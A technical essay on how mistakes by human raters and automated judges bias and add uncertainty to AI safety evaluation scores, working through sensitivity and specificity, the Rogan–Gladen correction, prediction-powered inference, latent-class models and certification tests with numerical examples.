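# Rater and labeller error as a source of uncertainty in AI safety evaluations

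## How a safety score is made and what can make it wrong

A safety evaluation of an AI model measures how often the model gives answers it should not, such as working instructions for a crime or encouragement to self-harm. Testers send the model a set of prompts and compare each answer with a written policy. The usual result is a violation rate, the share of answers that break the policy. Developers consult such rates before they release a model, and customers and policymakers use them to compare models.

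Comparing the answers with the policy depends on human judgement. People either label the answers themselves or label examples for an automated judge, a model that then labels the answers. These people, called raters, labellers or annotators, make mistakes, which adds uncertainty to the score. So does the limited number of items in the test, which testers worry about more often. An item is one thing for a rater to judge, usually a prompt together with the model's answer. Which source adds more uncertainty depends partly on how the score is produced.

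### From prompt to percentage

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry nonprofit MLCommons, is a well-documented example. Three suppliers wrote its prompts, which cover 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to legal and medical advice (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). Some prompts are direct requests for something harmful, and others add a pretext, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category, and MLCommons keeps them secret so that developers cannot train on them. The model being tested answers each prompt with no follow-up.

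Labelling 12,000 answers by hand for every model would be slow and hard to repeat, so a group of language models labels them instead. MLCommons first trained some of these models to apply the policy, using a sample of answers labelled by raters from two contractors. Three raters marked each answer as violating or nonviolating, and the majority decided the label. MLCommons then checked the automated judge against human ratings of a small share of answers. The score is the percentage of answers the judge flags, so 120 flagged answers out of 12,000 give a violation rate of 1%. MLCommons converts this score into one of five grades. The top grade requires a rate of 0.1% or less, which means at most 12 flagged answers, and the other four depend on the ratio between the model's rate and that of a reference system.

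A majority vote among raters removes some mistakes, but not those that all the raters share. If three raters err independently, each on 10% of the items, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% of them.

Human error can therefore affect the score in two ways. When raters label the model's answers directly, each wrong label changes the count by one. When an automated judge labels them, human error enters earlier, through the labels used to train and check the judge. Wrong training labels can give the judge a wrong boundary, which it then applies to every model in the test, and wrong labels in the checking sample distort the estimate of the judge's accuracy. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) list training and aligning judges among the main uses of human labels and warn that even consistent raters may be inaccurate.

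### Sampling error, bias and variance

Another 12,000 prompts, chosen just as well, would have produced a slightly different rate. This is sampling error, which arises because a test uses only some of the possible items. All other error is non-sampling error, including mistakes by raters and automated judges. Survey researchers have long traced such errors through each stage of data collection, using a framework called total survey error. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) applies that framework to machine learning and argues that faulty measurement is a source of uncertainty in its own right. The paper is about model predictions, but the distinction applies equally to test scores.

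Two further terms describe how an error behaves. Imagine repeating the whole evaluation many times, with new prompts and new labels. The scores would scatter around some average. Their variance is the average squared distance from that average, and their bias is the gap between the average and the true violation rate. The mean squared error, the average squared distance between score and truth, combines the two:

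mean squared error = bias² + variance

The sampling part of the variance has a simple formula. For a rate p measured on n independent items, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a measured violation rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points for a test of 1,000 items and 0.09 for one of 12,000. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate, so it runs from about 0.4% to 1.6% in the smaller test and from about 0.8% to 1.2% in the larger one.

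Adding prompts does not reduce the bias from wrong labels. Suppose the true violation rate is 0.5% and wrong labels raise the average score to 1%. The root mean squared error is 0.59 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and 0.51 with 12,000. Using twelve times as many prompts barely reduces this error, but it shrinks the error bar around the wrong score to less than a third of its width.

AILuminate has a bias of this sort by design. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the judge to miss few violations, so it flags many acceptable answers. From what they had observed, they considered the judge's errors a larger source of error than the choice of prompts or the randomness of the model's answers. They add that the reference system's score carries the same bias, which in their view substantially reduces the effect on grades. That seems too strong for a grade based on a ratio, because adding the same amount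 of error to both rates pulls their ratio towards one. Suppose a model has a true violation rate of 0.2%, the reference system has a true rate of 0.8%, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers from both. The true ratio is 0.25, but the measured rates are about 1.2% and 1.8%, a ratio of 0.67, and the model drops from "Very Good" to "Good".

### What ordinary error bars cover

Researchers have only recently begun to attach error bars to model evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that question-and-answer tests mostly lacked them and proposed a textbook statistical method, which treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions and reports the standard error beside the score. For labels of zero or one, his formula is the one given above. He also corrected for questions that come in groups, such as several about one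 passage, which carry less information than independent questions because a model tends to do well or badly on the whole group. On one reading test, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

Miller split the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the model's answers. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the second part. In his worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and however many times each question is asked, the cut can't exceed two thirds.

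In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) used millions of individual results to measure data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently on different runs. When he compared two models on the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it was about twice the data noise. In a safety test, prediction noise would appear as a model refusing a prompt on one run and complying on the next. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, so the proportions may differ for safety scores.

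The simple formula is also unreliable when violations are rare. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals of this type, which rest on the central limit theorem (CLT), suit tests with thousands of items but are misleading for small ones. With 300 items and a measured rate of 1%, the interval extends below zero. With no violations at all, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model's true violation rate is known to be exactly zero.

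Miller and Wang both take the score on each item as given and include no term for labelling error. Their error bars can still capture some of it. Labelling errors that are independent across items add scatter to the observed scores, and a standard error computed from those scores includes that scatter. It does not account for bias, or for errors that recur across items because the same rater or judge made them. Even this narrower kind of error bar is not yet routine. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, finds that testers often treat models as though they gave the same output every time.

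### Agreement between raters

Nobody knows the correct labels in advance, so most teams look for labelling mistakes by asking two or more people to label the same items and measuring how often they agree. The share of matching labels is called raw agreement. It can mislead because two raters who label at random will still match some of the time, and will nearly always match when one label is much more common than the others.

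Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With Pₒ for the observed agreement and Pₑ for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of one means perfect agreement and zero means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance. It is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can also be used with more than two raters and with missing labels. The table shows three invented outcomes for raters A and B, who each label 1,000 items.

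| | 10 flags each, 2 shared | 10 flags each, none shared | 500 flags each, 492 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag a violation | 2 | 0 | 492 |
| Only A flags it | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Only B flags it | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Neither flags it | 982 | 980 | 492 |
| Raw agreement | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.97 |

Raters who never agree on a violation still reach 98% raw agreement, because nearly all the items are plainly acceptable. The same 16 disagreements have little effect on kappa when there are 500 violations but a large effect when there are ten. Krippendorff's alpha matches kappa to two decimals in all three columns. Yet A and B report identical violation rates in every column. Agreement is measured item by item, while opposite mistakes cancel in the total score, so the level of agreement does not directly show the error in the score.

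*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write software, compares automated judges with human annotators. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, reached a kappa of 0.85 on violations of file-reading limits but −0.01 on damage to the system environment, where violations were sparse. The paper attributes the low value to this rarity, which mechanically lowers kappa even though the labels mostly match. For the same reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha.

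The explanation is correct but incomplete. Kappa is unstable in such data, and one more shared violation in the first column of the table would raise it from 0.19 to 0.29. But when violations are rare, a kappa near zero also means that the judge and the human flagged almost none of the same violations, which are what the test is meant to count. A report that gives the four counts, as in the table, leaves less to interpretation than one that gives any single coefficient.

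Agreement between raters also does not show that their labels are correct. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but all wrong. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers for *Data Annotation as Measurement*. They argue that annotators, similarly, may agree because they all misread the concept in the same way.

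Errors in human labels also affect checks of automated judges, which usually treat the human label as the truth. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns chatbot answers to users with signs of psychosis, compared three judges with a human consensus and found kappas between 0.56 and 0.75. Wherever the consensus was wrong and the judge was right, the comparison counts the judge as wrong.

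### Slips, misread guidelines and reasonable disagreement

A wrong label can come from a brief lapse of attention or a lasting misunderstanding, and the two affect a score differently. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats the error in a label as the sum of three parts: the difficulty of the item, a stable tendency of the annotator, and situational noise that varies between occasions. In one of the paper's examples, an annotator labels "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true and later as false, which is situational noise. In another, an annotator without medical knowledge labels a true claim about vitamin D as false both times. This is a stable tendency, and asking again will not reveal it.

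The AILuminate safety policy, for example, permits a story in which one bank robber urges another on, but the model may not encourage a robbery itself. A tired rater might flag one such story by accident. A rater who missed the exception would flag all of them, and if the guideline was unclear, the other two raters might well make the same mistake, producing perfect agreement and a unanimous vote. Ghosh and colleagues list clearer guidelines and more frequent meetings with annotators among the improvements their method needs.

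Some differences between raters involve no mistake. The same policy allows discussion of historical hatred as long as it portrays victims respectfully, and two careful people can differ on whether a passage does. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reserves the word "error" for labels given for an invalid reason, such as an accident or a misunderstood instruction. Raters' reasons therefore help distinguish errors from other differences. In VariErr, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, annotators explained their labels, and the explanations were then judged in a second round on whether they supported those labels, according to *EVADE* (2025).

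Mistakes may explain only a minority of disagreements between raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between model answers. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. The figure may not hold for safety violation labels, because preferences leave more room for taste than a safety policy does. Researchers also dispute whether legitimate disagreement should count as error.

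A safety score can depend heavily on who labels the answers. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians labelled the same 50 answers from medical AI systems. One found 52% of them appropriate and the other 70%. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.47. Together with those rates, this implies that they disagreed on about 13 answers, 11 of which only the second clinician found appropriate. The study attributes the modest kappa partly to skewed labels, but skew explains little of it, because Gwet's AC1, a coefficient less sensitive to skew, was only 0.50. The sample of answers and clinicians is small, but the choice of prompts cannot explain the 18-point gap, since both clinicians read the same answers. An ordinary error bar on either clinician's figure, with a standard error of about seven points, would not show where the gap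 came from.

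## What labelling mistakes do to a measured violation rate

Sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) measure how accurately a rater or an automated judge labels answers. Sensitivity is the share of true violations labelled "violation", and specificity is the share of acceptable answers labelled "acceptable". A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 misses one violation in ten, a false-safe rate of 10%. If its specificity is 0.98, it also flags one acceptable answer in fifty, a false-unsafe rate of 2%. If 1% of a model's answers break the policy, even a judge this accurate will produce a measured violation rate of about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate.

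### How wrong labels bias the score

Call the true violation rate π. The judge flags a share Se of the violations, which adds π·Se to the measured rate. It also flags a share 1 − Sp of the acceptable answers, which adds (1 − π)(1 − Sp). On average, then, the measured rate q is

q = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation for medical tests, where π is the share of people who have a disease. For the judge above, q = 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288. In a test of 12,000 items, the expected counts are as follows.

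| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Acceptable answers | 238 | 11,642 | 11,880 |
| All answers | 346 | 11,654 | 12,000 |

The measured violation rate is 2.88% when the true rate is 1%, a bias of 1.88 percentage points. More than two thirds of the flags are false because acceptable answers far outnumber violations. This problem is not visible in overall accuracy. The judge is right on 97.9% of the items, but a judge that flagged nothing would be right on 99%. A model that never broke the policy would still score 2%, far too high for AILuminate's top grade.

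With perfect labels, the sampling standard error at 12,000 items would be 0.09 points, about a twentieth of the 1.88-point bias. The two would be equal at n ≈ 28, where √(0.01 × 0.99/n) = 0.0188. In any larger test, this judge's mistakes cause more error than sampling does. The standard error that testers would report, which includes variation from false alarms, is 0.15 points at 12,000 items and would equal the bias at about 79 items. The reported 95% interval, from 2.6% to 3.2%, is well above the true rate of 1%.

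Reversing this order would require a much better judge. With sensitivity still at 0.90, the bias falls below 0.09 points only when specificity reaches about 99.8%, or one false alarm in roughly 520 acceptable answers.

False alarms push the score up and missed violations pull it down:

q − π = (1 − π)(1 − Sp) − π(1 − Se)

In the example, false alarms add 1.98 percentage points to the measured violation rate and misses subtract 0.10. These effects cancel when the true rate π equals (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is 16.7% for this judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw measured rate is too high when the true rate is below this value and too low when it is above. The same judge therefore makes a safe model look worse than it is and a very unsafe one look better.

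False positives and false negatives offset each other in the measured rate, so a small net bias is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits systems that recommend films and products, using a judge to check whether each recommended title exists in the catalogue. The judge made 8 false-positive and 16 false-negative errors, but these shifted the measured rate by only 4 percentage points. The same error rates could have shifted it much further on a set with a different mix of real and invented titles.

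### Comparing two models

Testers often care less about the exact rate than about which of two models is safer. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for models A and B, the false-alarm terms partly drop out when one score is subtracted from the other:

q_A − q_B = (Se + Sp − 1)(π_A − π_B)

The factor Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags violations and acceptable answers equally often. Here it is 0.88. Models with true rates of 1% and 2% would score 2.88% and 3.76%, so they keep their order and the gap shrinks only from 1 percentage point to 0.88. The added sampling noise makes the gap harder to detect, and its effect is larger than that of the shrinkage. With 12,000 separate items for each model, the gap is 6.4 standard errors under perfect labels and 3.8 under this judge's labels.

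All of this assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both models. Suppose instead that model B writes short, plain refusals, and the judge wrongly flags only 0.5% of its acceptable answers. Model A explains its refusals at length, and the judge still wrongly flags 2% of its acceptable answers. Model B then scores 2.29% with a true rate of 2%, and model A scores 2.88% with a true rate of 1%, so the riskier model looks safer. If A's figures stay the same, this reversal occurs whenever the judge wrongly flags less than about 1.1% of B's acceptable answers.

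*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data from two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answering biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind and another put it 11.5 points behind, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Both judges were far worse at grading Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (J of 0.38 and 0.53). These judges were grading correctness, and most safety judges are probably better, but a small difference in specificity matters more when violations are rare.

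Judge errors can also change the order of a longer ranking. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) ranked seven methods for estimating how far to trust a model's answer. When a poor judge decided which answers were correct, the method that was best by human labels often ranked fourth to sixth.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If testers know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can run the equation backwards. Collecting the terms in π gives q = π(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and solving for π gives

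π̂ = (q̂ + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

where the hats mark estimates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. In the running example it subtracts the 2 points that come from false alarms and divides the remaining 0.88 by 0.88, which returns exactly 1%.

In practice nobody knows Se and Sp exactly. Testers estimate them from a verified set, a collection of items with carefully checked labels, by counting how often the judge is right on each type. Errors in those estimates pass into the corrected rate. A small error in q̂ moves the result by 1/(Se + Sp − 1) times as much. An error in specificity moves it by (1 − π)/(Se + Sp − 1) times as much, and an error in sensitivity by π/(Se + Sp − 1) times as much, in the opposite direction. Squaring these multipliers, applying them to the variance of each estimated share and adding the results gives

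Var(π̂) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/(Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of judged items, m₀ the number of verified acceptable answers and m₁ the number of verified violations. The formula treats the verified set and the main test as separate samples.

At a violation rate of 1%, the corrected rate is much more sensitive to errors in specificity than to errors in sensitivity. A one-point error in specificity shifts it by about 1.1 points, while a one-point error in sensitivity shifts it by about 0.01. Suppose testers verify a random sample of 505 answers and find 500 acceptable ones and five violations. Uncertainty about specificity then contributes 0.70 points to the standard error of the corrected rate. The 12,000 judged items contribute 0.17, and uncertainty about sensitivity contributes only 0.15, even though the sensitivity estimate rests on five answers.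 The combined standard error is 0.74 points. Testers would need about 8,200 verified acceptable answers to reduce the contribution from specificity to 0.17, and verifying that many would take most of the labour the automated judge was meant to save.

The correction is still worthwhile here, since it replaces a bias of 1.88 points with a standard error of 0.74. With fewer than about 70 verified acceptable answers, it would make the estimate less accurate on average. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis of disease surveys which also found that the corrected figure can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one.

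In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, the corrected rate depends heavily on a few verified cases. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infected women and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected women. Corrected for these error rates, the estimated prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate would have been 5.7% with no false positives in the validation study, and negative with two.

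The corrected violation rate is negative whenever the measured rate is lower than the estimated false-unsafe rate. In the running example, testers expect ten false alarms among the 500 verified acceptable answers. They have about an 8% chance of finding 15 or more, which would put the estimated false-unsafe rate at 3% or higher and the corrected violation rate below zero. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, report that negative estimates are common in COVID-19 antibody surveys. In the catalogue audit, specificity for the film data was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

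The correction also cannot recover missed violations when a judge raises no flags, because q̂ is then zero and the formula returns zero or less whatever the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with customer-transaction agents in which the judge flagged nothing but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

Better intervals deal with part of this. The simple interval of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues adjust it by adding one imaginary correct label and one imaginary wrong label to each half of the verified set, so that a judge with no observed mistakes is not treated as perfect. Another option is to simulate the uncertainty, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026)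 did for a classifier that decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar comments. In the verified set, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study redrew both figures 10,000 times from binomial distributions, resampled the papers each time and took the middle 95% of the corrected results as the interval. It also set negative estimates to zero, which does not make them more informative.

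### Building a verified set

How testers choose items to check determines what they can learn. Many would start with the flagged answers, since those are few and interesting. In the running example, they would find that only 31% of flags are correct, a figure called the positive predictive value, but they would learn nothing about the violations the judge missed. There are 12 of those among 11,654 unflagged answers, so a checker would have to read about 970 unflagged answers to find one. A random sample of all answers covers flagged and unflagged ones in proportion but contains few violations, so testers who want a usable sensitivity estimate usually have to add violations from elsewhere.

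When the violation rate is low, having few violations in a random sample matters less than it seems. For the judge in the example, the best split under the variance formula is about 46 acceptable answers for every violation, and the random sample of 500 acceptable answers and five violations is already close to that. For a model that breaks the policy half the time, much more of the checking should go towards estimating sensitivity. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot, for instance ten items of each type, to see where further checking would narrow the interval most.

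People who check the labels should not see the judge's verdict. In the catalogue audit, the labelling form displayed it, and *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that this makes people more likely to agree with the judge. The judge then appears more sensitive and more specific than it is, and the correction comes out too small. Blind adjudication, in which the checker sees only the prompt, the answer and the policy, prevents this. Checkers should also review items on which the original rater and the judge agreed, because a review limited to disagreements will never find a mistake that both of them made.

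Even careful checkers make mistakes, and the correction can't remove them. Suppose specialists verify a random sample of answers, missing 5% of the violations and wrongly flagging 1% of the acceptable answers. At a true violation rate of 1%, they would report 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.94%. If their errors are unrelated to the judge's, the judge will seem to catch only 45% of "violations", because about half of the answers the specialists flagged were acceptable. With that figure and the matching specificity, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the specialists' 1.94% instead of the true 1%.

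If the verified set is random, the correction estimates the rate that the checkers would have reported had they labelled everything. This holds even when the judge and the checkers share mistakes, although shared mistakes make the judge look more accurate. The correction replaces the judge's 2% false-unsafe rate with the checkers' 1% rate.

### Estimating error rates without verified labels

Testers who have several raters but no trusted labels can try to infer the raters' error rates from the pattern of their disagreements. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard model in 1979, using doctors' assessments of patients as their example. Each item has a true label that nobody observes, and each rater has a personal sensitivity and specificity. The probability that three raters all flag an item is then

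π·Se₁·Se₂·Se₃ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − Sp₃)

with similar expressions for the other seven patterns of flags. Statisticians call this a latent-class model. A computer fits it by alternating between two steps. It starts with rough guesses of the true labels, such as the majority votes, and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses those rates to update the probability that each item is a violation, giving more weight to accurate raters, and repeats the steps until the figures settle.

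If nothing else is known, at least three raters are needed to estimate the true violation rate, π, along with each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Three raters' yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, which supply seven independent frequencies, exactly enough to estimate π, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two raters supply only three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

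Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the raters' mistakes are independent given the true label. A confusing guideline breaks that condition. Suppose three raters each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, as before, and miss violations independently, but all three misread the same clause and wrongly flag the same 2% of acceptable answers. When fitted to a very large set of these labels, the model estimates a violation rate of 2.96%, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 99.99%. It counts the shared false alarms as true violations because the raters agree on them. The estimated violation rate is slightly worse than the raw score of 2.88%, and the model also overstates the raters' accuracy. With three raters, fitting the model uses all the observed frequencies, leaving none to test the independence assumption.

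It is doubtful that raters with the same training and guidelines, or automated judges trained on similar data, make independent errors, so a latent-class estimate needs some verified items as a check. Ilia and Aziz combine the two in their question-answering study. Their model treats the correctness of each answer as unobserved, gives every judge its own error rates, and allows for mistakes by the human annotators. They found that only 14 of 61 papers in their field that relied on automated judges had checked the judges against human labels.

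### Combining human and automated labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the verified set only to estimate the judge's error rates. But if that set is a random sample of the test, it also provides direct evidence about the violation rate. In the running example, the 505 human labels alone would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.44 points, if the labels are correct. The correction has a standard error of 0.74 points even though it also uses 12,000 automated labels, so the testers would do better to discard the judge's labels.

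Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes use of both kinds of evidence. It starts with the judge's rate on the main test and subtracts the judge's average error on the verified set:

π̂ = q̂ − (judge's rate on the verified set − human rate on the verified set)

There is no need to estimate sensitivity or specificity. A refinement called PPI++ starts instead from the human rate and lets the judge adjust it by a limited amount:

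π̂ = human rate on the verified set + λ(q̂ − judge's rate on the verified set)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 the judge has no influence. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the smallest variance, so a poor judge receives little weight. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for all these methods. The table applies the formulas to the running example, with results in percentage points.

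| Method | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score, 12,000 items | 1.88 | 0.15 |
| 505 human labels alone | 0 | 0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | about 0 | 0.74 |
| PPI | 0 | 0.65 |
| PPI++ | about 0 | 0.38 |

The best λ here is about 0.3, and the gain over human labels alone is modest. The 12,000 automated labels add about as much precision as 180 more human labels would. If the judge's specificity were 0.998 instead of 0.98, they would add as much as about 1,200. All these standard errors are approximate because the verified set is expected to contain only five violations, but the ranking of the methods is unlikely to change.

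Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that a well-tuned PPI++ has the smallest variance possible for yes-or-no labels. They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two model answers. They used human labels for a tenth of the comparisons, about 40 to 50 in each set, to compute 90% intervals for how often one model beat another. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, those from PPI 35 to 44, and those from the Rogan–Gladen correction 76 to 96, which is most of the possible range. Intervals from raw judge scores were narrow, but for some pairs of models they never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits. The win rates were near 50% and the paper's simulations go no lower than 10%, so the methods were not tested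 at violation rates as low as 1%.

Rogan–Gladen's one real advantage is that the verified set may have a different mix of items from the test. Suppose testers build a verified set in which half the answers are violations. On that set the judge's rate is 4 points too low, because misses outnumber false alarms. PPI would add those 4 points to the score of 2.88% and give 6.88%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would still be 1% on average, because sensitivity is measured only on violations and specificity only on acceptable answers. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

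Their argument holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rates in both sets. That is doubtful when the verified set comes from another model's answers or consists of unusually blatant violations. In the biology comparison, Fiedler applied error rates estimated on one model to both models. The measured difference already had the wrong sign, and the correction increased it from 12.7 points to 33.0 with the first judge. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, got the sign right but overstated the difference at about 14 points instead of 4.8. For a safety test with a low violation rate, a random sample of the model's own answers combined with PPI++ seems the better default. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when such a sample is unavailable and there is good evidence that the judge's error rates are stable.

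### Testing whether a model is below a limit

A developer may only need to show that the violation rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the misclassification equation to this decision. Its test assumes that the model's violation rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the judge's score is low enough to reject that assumption. The test aims to certify no more than 5% of models exactly at the limit.

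The method first calculates the score that the judge would give a model exactly at the limit. With α = 2% and the judge from the example, that score is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.76%. It then subtracts a safety margin of 1.645 standard errors, which include the uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity and specificity. With 505 verified answers, the margin is 1.14 percentage points, so a model passes if its score is below 2.62%. A model with a true rate of 1%, half the limit, scores 2.88% on average and, by the paper's formulas, passes a little over a third of the time. A test that used only the 505 human labels would pass it almost half the time.

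Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which using the judge improves on human labels alone, and note that it is harder to meet when the model's failure rate is lower. In the example, specificity would have to exceed about 99.55%. They also compare their test with an ideal version in which the judge's error rates are known exactly, and call the difference in performance the "oracle gap", which can be very large. If sensitivity and specificity were known exactly in the example, the passing score would rise to 3.47% and the same model would pass nearly every time. The 12,000 automated labels would therefore be enough for the decision if the testers knew the judge's error rates more precisely.

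The paper's experiments cover more common failures. In a simulation with a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 automated ones, the judge-assisted test was better than human labels alone only when the judge was good. Results were similar for small models that classified toxic comments and hate speech, and for Alpaca-7B's answers to prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. All the methods kept wrongful certifications near the intended 5%. PPI usually certified more of the models that deserved it, and no method matched the ideal version. The paper accepts this loss of power in return for a test that shows how good the judge is and which kind of mistake it makes.

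The paper's theorem bounds the risk of wrongful certification by 5% plus remainder terms that vanish only as both kinds of verified items become numerous. With five verified violations, the finite-sample control promised in the abstract is therefore approximate, and the paper warns that its approximations may fail when failures are rare. It also states that any bias in the human labels carries over into the certificate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) identifies the estimate behind the test as the Rogan–Gladen correction and proposes a different estimate, the most likely failure rate subject to limits on how bad the judge can be.

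### Bounds when the error rates are unknown

Many evaluations report no verified set, or only an overall accuracy for the judge. Economists have a method for expressing the resulting uncertainty without assuming values for the missing figures. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply it to nonresponse in election polls. They find the largest mean squared error an estimate could have in any situation consistent with what is known, and call its square root the total margin of error.

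Their example is a 2024 poll answered by 1,532 people, about 1.4% of those the pollsters tried to reach. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. If nothing is known about the people who did not answer, his true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The best single estimate is the midpoint of that range, 50.1%, with a total margin of error of 49.3 points. The margin falls to 19.7 points if we assume that his support among the people who did not answer is between 30% and 70%. If we assume instead that it is no higher than his support among respondents and at most 10 points lower, the estimate becomes 49.5%, with a margin of 5.1 points.

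Dominitz and Manski work out only the case of missing answers, though they consider the extension to other errors straightforward in principle. A simple version for wrong labels needs only the share of items the judge gets wrong. The true violation rate is the measured rate minus that share if all the errors are false alarms, and the measured rate plus that share if they are all missed violations. A report with a score of 2.88% and a judge accuracy of 97.9% is therefore compatible with any true rate from 0.8% to 5.0%. The total margin of error is about 2.1 points, compared with a sampling standard error of 0.15 points.

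Partial knowledge about each type of error gives tighter bounds. Suppose experience with similar judges suggests that sensitivity is between 0.80 and 1 and specificity is between 0.975 and 0.985. Putting the extremes into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a violation rate between 0.39% and 1.76%. The midpoint is 1.07%, and the total margin, including sampling error, is about 0.71 percentage points. Testing on an unlimited number of prompts would reduce that margin only to 0.68 points.

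## Why errors shared by a rater do not average out as the test grows

Suppose 20 raters label the answers in a safety test, one rater per answer, and each mislabels 1% of answers through lapses of attention. A test with 2,000 answers would have about 20 wrong labels, give or take four or five, and that variation shifts the score by about 0.2 percentage points. A test with 20,000 answers would have about 200 wrong labels, give or take 14, which shifts the score by only 0.07 points. The lapses still bias the score by the same amount on average, but the random variation around that average shrinks as the test grows, just as sampling error does.

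Making a test longer does not average out its raters' habits. Suppose the 20 raters come from a large pool in which half are strict and half are lenient. Given the same answers, a strict rater flags 14.2% of them and a lenient one 5.8%, so the pool as a whole flags 10%. If 12 of the 20 happen to be strict, the score will be near 10.8% whether the test has 2,000 items or two million, and if only eight are strict, it will be near 9.2%. The number of strict raters typically differs from ten by about two, which alone gives the score a standard error of 0.95 points.

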